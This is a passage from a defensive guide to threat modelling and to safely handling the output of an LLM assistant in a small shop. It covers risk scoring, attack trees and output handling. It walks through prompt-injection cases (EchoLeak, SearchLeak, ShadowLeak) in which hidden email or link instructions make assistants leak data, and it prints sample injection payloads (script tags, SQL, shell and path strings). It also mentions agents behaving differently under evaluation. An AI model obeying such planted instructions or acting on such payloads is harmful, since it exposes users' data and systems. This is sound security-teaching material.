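In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to draft STPA analyses. They found hazards that an analyst studying aircraft or medical pumps would have no reason to consider, including unlogged model calls, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and two results that came from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. They turned these and other hazards into 29 rules for the tool. When the tool then analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 26 of the rules, while a weaker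 pair recovered 15. Tetteh and colleagues counted a rule as recovered if the text matched certain word patterns, so these figures are limited evidence of the quality of the reasoning, but the gap is still a reason for caution when using weaker models for the analysis.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In one of the unsafe actions they identified, the human safety team correctly orders the agent to stop, but only after the damage is done, because the warning sat in a queue or the approval took too long. The shop's staff could have the same problem if the assistant began overpaying at midnight and nobody looked at the account until nine. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, so they could show that such failures were possible but not how often they happen.

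STPA is a lot of work for a small team. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Rismani and colleagues tried it on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. They found that the steps can be applied to AI but need adapting, partly because nobody can fully explain how a generative model reaches its output. The shop could reserve STPA for actions that move money or change records, and use FMEA's quicker list for the rest.

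### Assuming the model may output anything

Both methods require a team to think of ways things could go wrong. A simpler approach is to assume the model may emit any output, then ask what the worst one would do at each downstream component, meaning any software, model or person that acts on the output.

The difference from a forecast is easy to write down. Let y be everything the model emits over some period, p(y) the probability of that output and h(y) the harm it does at one component. Then:

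expected harm = the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all possible outputs

worst harm = the largest value of h(y)

Nobody knows p(y) for a language model, and it changes with every update. But the shop can often work out h(y), because it depends on software that the shop wrote or configured. For example, a developer can find the worst that model output could do to the order database by reading the permissions of the assistant's login. The worst output could delete every order if the login has permission to delete them, but no output can delete anything through a read-only login.

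The shop caps the amount of each refund but not the number of refunds, and a bad note in the assistant's memory may cause harm months later, so it matters that y covers a period and not just one message.

The assumption covers the white text, the dishonest employee and the honest customer with the kettle, because it applies no matter why the model produced the output. It still holds if the model changes, and it doesn't depend on tests. That is useful because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Engineers in other fields reason similarly. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that need no probabilities, such as designing a system to fail safely and dividing it into compartments to stop damage spreading. Microsoft makes a milder version of the assumption when it recommends controls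 that work even if the model misunderstands what someone wants.

The assumption helps much less where the downstream component is a person. If a cake contains nuts, the worst reply the shop could send is "It contains no nuts", but the same reply is correct for many other cakes. A filter can remove code from a draft because code looks different from a letter, but a false sentence looks just like a true one. Similarly, the doctor who reads "severe" where the output should say "moderate" can't tell from the word alone that it is wrong. Somebody or something has to compare the output with the facts to catch such errors.

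Missing output is also easy to overlook. A designer who asks what the worst refund request would do may never think of the customer who should have received a refund but didn't, although the first row of the STPA table covers this case. A designer who examines replies one at a time will also miss unfair treatment of Polish speakers.

Taken literally, the assumption would also rule out nearly everything useful, because any assistant that writes to customers could write something terrible. It works best as a first pass, to remove the harms that the shop can easily make impossible. The team then needs some idea of how likely the remaining harms are.

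### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom made a similar assumption in official advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

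The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks include permissions that software checks only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover specification gaming, deception and unforeseen abilities, along with manipulation by attackers. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an outcome.

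The double refund for the kettle shows why behaviour needs more than one category. The model did nothing strange, so a team that looked only for odd behaviour would miss the fault. It is structural, and would become an accountability problem once the shop tried to explain the missing £30 from incomplete records. The agencies recommend STPA by name because security risks often emerge from interactions between components.

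The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The obvious objection is that this is too cautious. Read strictly, it would rule out the shop's assistant, which handles home addresses, and probably most customer service agents. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions and notes that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies say little about the drawbacks of not using agents. If employees answer the shop's 50,000 daily emails instead, they will make mistakes too, and some customers will wait longer for money the shop owes them.

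Doshi and colleagues suggest more targeted caution. Their rules stop a calendar agent from taking the few combinations of steps that could cause a loss, make it ask the user about doubtful ones and let the rest proceed. But Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all, and their evidence comes from a design check on one small agent. The agencies are writing for hospitals and power companies as well as shops, and they do advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding as experience grows.

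Whether an action can be reversed is a more useful test for the shop than how sensitive it is. An employee can correct a draft before it goes out, so the assistant can write drafts about almost anything as long as somebody has time to read them. A refund is harder to recover once the customer has spent it. Under the agencies' advice, the shop should hold each refund for a few hours before paying it, even though this would delay some customers' money.

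## Estimating impact and setting priorities

A team that has worked through catalogues, failure modes and unsafe actions may have listed a hundred threats but have time to address only ten. Teams usually choose by estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then combining the two estimates.

### Likelihood times impact

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The simplest combination is multiplication:

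risk = likelihood × impact

If the shop pays a £30 refund twice on 100 occasions a year, it loses £3,000 a year. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing £20,000 is an expected loss of £2,000 a year, so under this rule the team fixes the double refunds first.

Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". Behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. When the impact is high and the likelihood is tiny, the result falsely reassures teams and pressures them to dismiss severe risks as unlikely.

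This is partly a complaint about units. "One in a million" is a likelihood per interaction, and multiplying it by the number of interactions gives a frequency, which works in the formula. The more serious problem is that the likelihood of a rare, severe failure is usually the number a team knows least about. If that estimate is 100 times too low, the calculated risk will be too.

Microsoft recommends prioritising risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Severe risks get attention even if they are rare. The response to rare risks may rely on people to review and escalate cases, while frequent risks need automatic controls. In the shop, drafts might greet customers by the wrong name 500 times a day, so software should compare the name with the order. There might be 40 questions about allergens a day, few enough for a trained employee to answer them all.

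Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), took a similar view in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It accepted that uncertainty might sometimes require more focus on a hazard's consequences than on its likelihood. In 2025, HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles of that framework.

### Why budgets still force a comparison

The best reply to Microsoft is that money and time are limited. If the shop faces ten severe threats and has the money and time to deal with only four, knowing that all ten are severe doesn't help it choose. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, calls worst-case thinking "only half of the cost-benefit equation". Worst-case thinking can also support opposite conclusions about whether to use the assistant. The assistant might give a fatal answer about nuts, but without it, a customer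 with an urgent question might wait three days for any answer.

English law offers a way to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it would avert while favouring safety. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, under which an employer may leave out a measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to that risk. A measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is therefore still required.

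The shop can reconcile Microsoft's rule with its critics' reply by using impact to decide which threats must have a written response, then likelihood to decide how to divide the money among them. A severe threat then stays on the list even if somebody guesses that it's unlikely.

Even with good estimates, funding measures in ranked order until the money runs out can be a poor use of a budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this can happen when the benefits of different measures are correlated. Suppose the shop can afford two of three measures: a filter for hidden text that would save £6,000 a year on its own, a second filter that would save £5,000, and a record of past refunds that would save £3,000. The two filters rank highest. But if the second filter catches only emails that the first also catches, the two filters together save £6,000 a year, while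 the first filter and the refund record save £9,000.

Many teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 on a grid called a risk matrix instead of estimating them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with this practice and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. One of the problems is range compression, in which very different risks get the same score. If a likelihood of 5 means "more than once a week", a fault that happens twice a week gets the same rating as one that happens 500 times a day.

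### How often a rare failure happens

If the shop's assistant fails once in 100,000 emails, then at 50,000 emails a day it fails about every two days, or 183 times a year. If each failure is a £50 refund that the shop didn't owe, the loss is about £9,150 a year. The shop might accept that loss, but the same failure rate would be alarming if each failure were a wrong answer about whether a product contains nuts.

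Tests can't easily rule out such a rate. Suppose the team runs 3,000 test emails and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The clean test is therefore compatible with 50 failures a day. The team would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, or six days' worth of real email, to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. It would also need a new set of tests for a new model. The calculation assumes that the test emails are a fair sample of the real ones, which isn't true if an attacker writes emails to cause a failure.

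*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast behaviour at a much larger volume of queries. The method estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary run. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a team can extrapolate from it. The forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times the tested volume. At that ratio, the shop could use 3,000 test emails to forecast behaviour across 3 million, or 60 days of operation.

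Where data are missing, teams have to rely on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a degree of belief and update it with evidence. Suppose the shop's developers expect one failure in 10,000 emails, and are about as confident as if they had already observed that rate in 10,000 emails. If 3,000 tests then produce no failures, the estimate falls to one in 13,000, or from about five failures a day to about four. Most of the estimate is still the developers' guess, so a range in the threat model, such as 4 to 50 failures a day, would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

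### Attack trees

A single likelihood is hard to guess for an attack with several steps. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into smaller parts that are easier to estimate. The goal goes at the top, and below it are the ways to reach it, each divided into steps. Some steps must all succeed, while others are alternatives. If the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the chance of another, two formulas give the probability of the whole:

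All steps must happen: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Any one is enough: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a fraudster spends a month trying to get a refund the shop doesn't owe. An injected email might mislead the model (probability 0.1), and the refund tool might then accept the model's request (0.5). Alternatively, the fraudster might steal a staff account (0.01) and use it to request the refund.

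Email route: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Either route: 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

The shop now adds a rule that the refund tool pays only when the warehouse has recorded a return, which cuts the chance that the tool accepts an injected request from 0.5 to 0.05. The risk from the email route falls to 0.005 and the total to about 0.015. Two thirds of the remaining risk comes from stolen accounts, so improving the refund tool again would achieve little, since the total would still be 0.01 even if the tool rejected every injected request.

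The total also covers only one fraudster. If ten try separately in the same month, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%, even with the new rule.

The weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. An email crafted well enough to mislead the model may also quote a real order number and a plausible amount, which makes the tool more likely to accept the request. If every email that misled the model also got past the tool, the original email route would have a probability of 0.1, twice the calculated figure. The team should estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, as in the chain for the delivery scam.

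### Two healthcare studies

In 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi published two studies that apply attack trees to the healthcare assistant they mapped with eight trust boundaries. Neither study uses the probability formulas.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed one attacker's goal in detail, interfering with medical procedures. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them:

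| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Procedures carried out without authorisation | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each likelihood reflects how much medical knowledge and technical skill an attacker would need for the route that looked most feasible. Prompt injection scored 4 because anyone who can type to the assistant can attempt it without medical knowledge. The researchers chose the ratings using their own judgement, informed by earlier literature, and had not yet checked them with doctors and security specialists.

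Basing the score on one route makes the analysis quick, but a goal with five easy routes gets the same likelihood as a goal with one easy route. The scale also measures how feasible an attack is, not how often anyone will try it. The trees contain only attacks, so they omit wrong diagnoses that the model produces unprompted. The ranking is a reasonable first sort, but the multiplied ratings have the same weakness as FMEA's risk priority numbers.

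*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* takes its numbers from records of known software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi matched each attack step to a comparable published vulnerability and borrowed its ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to compare flaws. The part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit is itself a product:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

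AV reflects how close the attacker must get, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges it needs, and UI whether a legitimate user must do something. If the steps are alternatives, the tree uses the highest E, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. If all the steps are necessary, it uses the lowest E, because the hardest step limits the attacker. Adding a fixed amount for impact gives an overall score out of 10.

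Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the prompt injection path with different defences, and rated the cost of each defence from 1 to 4:

| Defences | Ease of exploitation (E) | Overall score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect every route to the prompt | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and label the prompt's contents | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
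| Protect every route and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

E is a score, not a probability, so the fall from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that 58% of attacks would fail. Nobody attacked a working system to produce these figures. Human approval doesn't change E in the last row because the lowest value in the chain is already 1.62, but Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend it as a safeguard for high-impact actions. Logs and alerts don't change E either, because they don't make an attack harder.

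The scores are also of little use for ranking paths. Across three attacker goals, 13 of the 15 paths scored exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that CVSS gives almost the same score to any path that starts from a network, needs no special access and has one severe effect, as most of these do. They warn that paths with the same score don't necessarily carry the same risk, and consider the change in score after a defence is added more informative than the score itself.

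That change depends heavily on how the tree describes the system. In the healthcare tree, an attacker must first gain control of the prompt's input, for example by hijacking a user's account or stealing a key, so protecting accounts and keys helps a lot. In the shop, any stranger can put text in the prompt by sending an email. Better logins wouldn't make that harder, so a team that copied the healthcare result would spend money on protections that don't address this attack.

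### Rating harms that have no price

The harm from a leaked address can't be measured in money the way a refund can. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary guide to assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It rates each harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.

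Whether the people at risk agreed to it matters too. HSE sets the limit of tolerable risk for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times stricter. The shop could rate four of its harms like this:

| Harm | Severity | Number affected | Reversible? | Agreed to the risk? |
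|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays a refund twice | Low | The shop | Often | Yes, the shop chose the assistant |
| A reply wrongly says a cake has no nuts | Possibly fatal | One customer per reply | No | No |
| A woman's former partner learns her address | Very high | One woman, perhaps her family | No | No, she never dealt with the shop |
| Polish speakers get fewer of the refunds they are owed | Low for each person | Thousands | Partly, if the shop finds and repays them | No |

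Adding these ratings into one total would hide how a harm rates on each measure. The Council of Europe suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. A team can follow that advice by giving a harm high priority if it rates badly on either severity or number of people affected. Within each priority group, the team should then rank irreversible harm and harm to people who never agreed to the risk higher.

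Averages can hide a group at higher risk. Suppose the assistant wrongly clears a food of nuts 183 times a year and one such reply in 1,000 is fatal. That is 0.18 deaths a year, or about one every five and a half years. Spread over a million customers, the yearly risk to each is about 0.2 in a million, below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But the risk falls entirely on customers with a nut allergy. If there are 10,000 of them, each faces a yearly risk of about 18 in a million, a level at which HSE expects further reductions wherever they are reasonably practicable. HSE's figures are guidelines drawn mainly from industrial hazards, so the shop shouldn't treat them as a test to pass, but the comparison shows why it should calculate the risk to allergic customers separately.

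The shop can use a price to choose between two ways of protecting customers with allergies, but it shouldn't use one to decide whether a leaked address is worth the staff time that the assistant saves. Some economists would object that every harm has a price in practice, because a shop that declines to spend £10,000 on preventing an injury has implicitly valued the injury at less. HSE does put monetary values on reductions in the risk of death and injury, but it treats the result as only one factor in a decision, partly because a balance of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may have to bear.

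### When many systems share a model

The Council of Europe also asks whether a system could do wider harm when others with similar functions operate alongside it. Suppose 100 shops use AI assistants, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain kind of complaint. On average, one shop gets it wrong, whether or not the shops' errors are independent. If they are independent, a customer who complains to three shops has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly rejected by all three. If all the shops rent the same model and it makes the same mistakes in every shop, the chance is 1%, or 10,000 times higher.

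Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared method of scoring people can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. When the shops share a model, one fraudster's white text may also work on all of them, and one faulty update can affect them all at once.

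Using different suppliers may help less than a team expects, because their models may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, which would affect the figures. Errors in forecasting may also not resemble errors in answering customers.

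*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) adds that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what independent models would have done, and on which models and questions the researcher chose. Two good models will agree on most easy questions because both are right. The shop only needs to know that two models' errors can coincide. If two models each miss one bad reply in 100, the chance that both miss the same reply could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but a team should measure the actual rate before relying on that figure.

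### Risks that no likelihood justifies

HSE divides risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever the benefits, unless they can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to allow them. A risk can be unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure to it was so difficult to control. The Council of Europe similarly allows for deciding not to develop or deploy an AI system because its use is incompatible with human rights.

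Microsoft applies this idea by advising teams to set clear "never do" boundaries early. Schneier's objection applies here, because a frightened team could ban anything by imagining a bad enough outcome. HSE similarly warns against basing decisions on unrealistic worst cases. The shop should therefore put a function on the list only if it can do without that function and the resulting harm would be grave, irreversible and borne by people who didn't agree to it. Refunds don't belong on the list, because the shop can bear the loss and customers benefit from quick payment.

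When the shop listed its assets, it considered banning two things: calling a food free of an allergen, and revealing one customer's address to another. Both bans pass, as does a ban on advising customers how to treat an injury.

As with the £50 limit, an instruction in the prompt isn't enough. If the model failed to follow the allergen instruction once in 100,000 emails, the shop would again have 183 failures a year. The shop could instead have a trained employee answer every question about food without the assistant. The address rule is harder to enforce, because customers often ask the shop to confirm where a parcel is going, and a reply that helps the person who lives there would be dangerous if her former partner received it.

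## Passing output safely to other software

Most programs that receive a language model's output can reliably separate instructions from data, even though the model can't. This gives the shop another chance to stop a misleading email, as long as its developers pass the output on in the right form.

The assistant's output is text that can mislead a reader, but it can also act as instructions when a program interprets it. A browser can run text between script tags as code, and a database treats DELETE as a command to remove records. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's output before it reaches other components. OWASP moved this risk from fifth to last in its 2026 ranking. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so passing the output on unchecked is like giving that person indirect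 access to the software that receives it. OWASP therefore recommends treating the model like any other user and checking what it sends before acting on it.

OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which is when people trust output that may be wrong, such as a draft that wrongly says a cake contains no nuts. Improper output handling can cause harm even if nobody reads the output, for example when a draft contains code that other software runs.

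| Receiver | What goes in | What the receiver does | Possible harm | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Draft reply | Treats tags as page structure or code | Code acts under an employee's login, or data leaks | Encoding and a content security policy |
| Database | Query | Runs it with the login's permissions | Orders leak or disappear | Fixed query templates, read-only account |
| Command shell | Command line | Starts every program it names | An attacker takes over the server | Fixed list of commands, no shell |
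| File system | File path | Follows it, even into other folders | Private files leak or are overwritten | Software chooses the path |
| Web client | Address | Sends a request from the shop's network | Outsiders reach internal systems, or data leaks | Fixed list of addresses |
| Package installer | Package name | Downloads the package and may run its code | Malicious software runs | List of approved packages |

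### A draft reply in a web browser

Suppose the shop builds its staff page by pasting each draft into the page's HTML, the language that describes web pages. A misleading email gets the model to include a script in its draft, so the browser receives this:

```html
<p>Sorry about the mug. <script>approveRefund(4417)</script></p>
```

The browser runs the script under the login of whoever opened the page. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting. The fix is to encode the draft, which means replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for displaying them:

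```html
<p>Sorry about the mug. &lt;script&gt;approveRefund(4417)&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

The employee now sees the script as text in the middle of an apology, which also suggests that something is wrong with the email.

Encoding has to match the place where the text will go. If the page turns part of a draft into a link, an address that starts with "javascript:" can run code when someone clicks it. HTML encoding may leave such an address unchanged because it needs no angle brackets. The page should therefore accept only links that start with "https:". The emailed reply needs the same care, because many customers' email programs also interpret HTML.

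A content security policy provides a second layer of protection. The server sends this policy with the page to specify where the browser may load scripts, images and other material from. If the shop allows scripts only from files on its own server, the browser will not run a script written into a draft, even if a developer forgot to encode the draft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend blocking everything by default and then allowing only what the page needs.

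### How Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data

Images need a policy too, because a browser fetches them without a click and an image's address can carry data. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data this way. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded like an ordinary business request, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it read the email along with internal documents. Its answer included an image whose address contained confidential details, and the browser sent those details out when it tried to load the image.

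Two other safeguards failed. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The content security policy blocked images from unknown addresses but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The image request therefore went to that service, which forwarded it to the attacker.

The security company Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a live AI product, but the leak occurred in research rather than in a known attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that hid data in a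 link the user had to click. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and instructions in the link tell Copilot to search the victim's mailbox. Copilot neutralised HTML only once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. By the time the HTML was neutralised, the browser had already requested an image in the answer. This time the request went through Bing's image search, which the policy allowed and which fetched outside addresses. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and records no exploitation.

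Varonis advises cleaning output when it is displayed and reviewing every allowed address that fetches other addresses. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy to stop this kind of leak, and they expect checks on the output's format to miss it, but they analysed public reports and ran no experiments. The shop has an easier option than Microsoft did, because its staff need only the text of the drafts. The page can show drafts as plain text and load no outside images.

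### An order lookup in a database

The usual defence for databases is a parameterised query. Suppose a program looks up an order by pasting a number from a customer's email into a query. If the customer writes `4417' OR 'a'='a` instead of a number, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE order_no = '4417' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the query returns every order. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the customer's text separately:

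```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE order_no = ?
```

The database treats the text that replaces the question mark only as a value, so it looks for an order whose number is the whole string and finds none.

This protection works only if a developer wrote the command. In the shop, the model writes the whole query, so there is no fixed command to protect. A misleading email could get it to write `SELECT name, address FROM orders`, a valid query that contains no customer text to separate. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot with this weakness. Its software took each query from the model's answer and ran it with a login that could use every table and every type of command. An attacker could exploit this with a plain-language request, without knowing SQL.

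OWASP's advice to use parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output is therefore incomplete. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives better advice for this case, which is not to run model-written SQL directly. The shop could instead write a fixed set of query templates and have the model choose one and fill in the details:

```json
{"lookup": "order_status", "order_no": "4417"}
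```

The shop's software checks that the template exists, then runs the query that belongs to it:

```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE order_no = ? AND customer_email = ?
```

The model supplies the order number, but mail intake supplies the sender's email address. If a woman's former partner poses as the friend who sent her a present but writes from his own account, the query finds nothing, however convincing his message is. Even if he forges the friend's email address, this template doesn't return the delivery address, so the model doesn't have it to put in its draft.

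Templates cover only the questions the developers expected. If staff want to ask something new, such as how many blue kettles arrived late last week, the model may have to write the query. The software should then limit what any query can do. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that opens its database connection in read-only mode, so that the database rejects commands to add, change or delete records. The system also returns at most 50 rows by default. According to the paper, read-only mode is more reliable than instructions in a prompt. That is surely right, but a database account without permission to write is safer still. In some databases, a later command can switch a connection out of read-only mode, but it can't give the account permissions the account lacks.

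Neither limit keeps data private. At 50 rows per email, 50,000 emails a day could still expose 2.5 million rows, and a query can combine every customer's address into a single row. The account should be unable to read columns that staff don't need. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a method that enforces a similar rule while the model writes the query, by blocking tokens that would lead to a forbidden column. For the types of query it covers, the method prevents any single query from using such a column. But it requires control over how the model picks tokens, which a shop that rents its model may not have, while many databases can restrict columns themselves.

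### Commands and file paths

A command shell is a program that runs other programs from typed instructions. It gives special meanings to some characters, such as the semicolon, which in many shells ends one command and starts another. Suppose the shop lets the assistant shrink customers' photographs of broken mugs by writing a shell command. If the model puts `mug.jpg; rm -r orders` where the file name should go, the shell processes the photograph and then deletes the `orders` folder.

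The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises never passing model output to a shell or to functions that run text as code. The shop can instead keep a fixed list of operations, such as "shrink photo", and have its software start the right program directly, with the file name as a separate argument. The semicolon is then treated as part of the file name. The software still needs to check the arguments, because some options may make an otherwise safe program overwrite files. A product whose whole purpose is to run generated code needs a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else.

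File paths have a similar problem, because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". When the model names a returns label to attach to a reply, it could give the path `labels/../staff/salaries.pdf`, which leads out of the labels folder and into the staff files. The software can work out the full path and reject anything outside the labels folder. Better still, the model can supply only the order number and let the software find the label.

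Two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, show that tool calls don't remove these problems. The Python version could run text supplied to a search filter as code. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) classes this flaw as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The .NET version let a file-transfer function write to any location. The recommended safeguard was a filter that checked the function's arguments against a list of allowed paths. Microsoft has fixed both flaws. The security company Cantina points out that the model worked as intended when it turned language into tool calls, and that the fault was that the toolkit trusted the results too much.

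### Web requests

When a server fetches an address that a model wrote, the request comes from inside the organisation's network, so it may reach internal systems that outsiders can't. Exploiting this access is called server-side request forgery. The address can also carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak.

A content security policy applies only to browsers, so it would not have stopped the flaw called ShadowLeak. Hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might not have appeared in any record kept by the user's browser or company. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

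If the shop's assistant checks parcels on a courier's website, the model should supply only the courier's name and the tracking number. The software can then build the web address from a fixed list of couriers. Where a model must choose addresses, Reddy and Gujral recommend a proxy, a server that makes requests on the model's behalf. The proxy should limit the size and duration of each response and refuse requests to private network addresses. It should also refuse long chains of redirects, because an allowed site can forward a request to one that isn't allowed.

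### Invented package names

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. The shop's assistant doesn't install packages, but the developers who maintain its refund tool may well use a coding assistant that suggests them.

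*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the newest broad measurement of how often models invent package names. Churilov collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one. An earlier study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others (4.8%), so the gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models, but the best rate has barely changed.

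The five models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. Churilov also reused the prompts from the 2024 study, and those prompts may since have entered the models' training data and made the rates look too low.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers don't seem to have rushed to exploit this, as 25 of 2,282 invented names appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one of those 25 packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose earlier packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

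Invented names can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real package names. The name had first appeared in a set of AI-written instructions for coding agents, and agents were already trying to run the package.

Rates are much higher when the request itself names a fake package, which a colleague may do after reading a bad tutorial. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on requests that nobody could fulfil. When a request involved a plausible but non-existent package or feature, models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote code for it 88% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. The largest model, with 671 billion, wrote code for all 22 requests involving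 fake JavaScript and Rust packages. The models caught misspelled names 86% of the time but invented code for correctly spelled fictional names 94% of the time.

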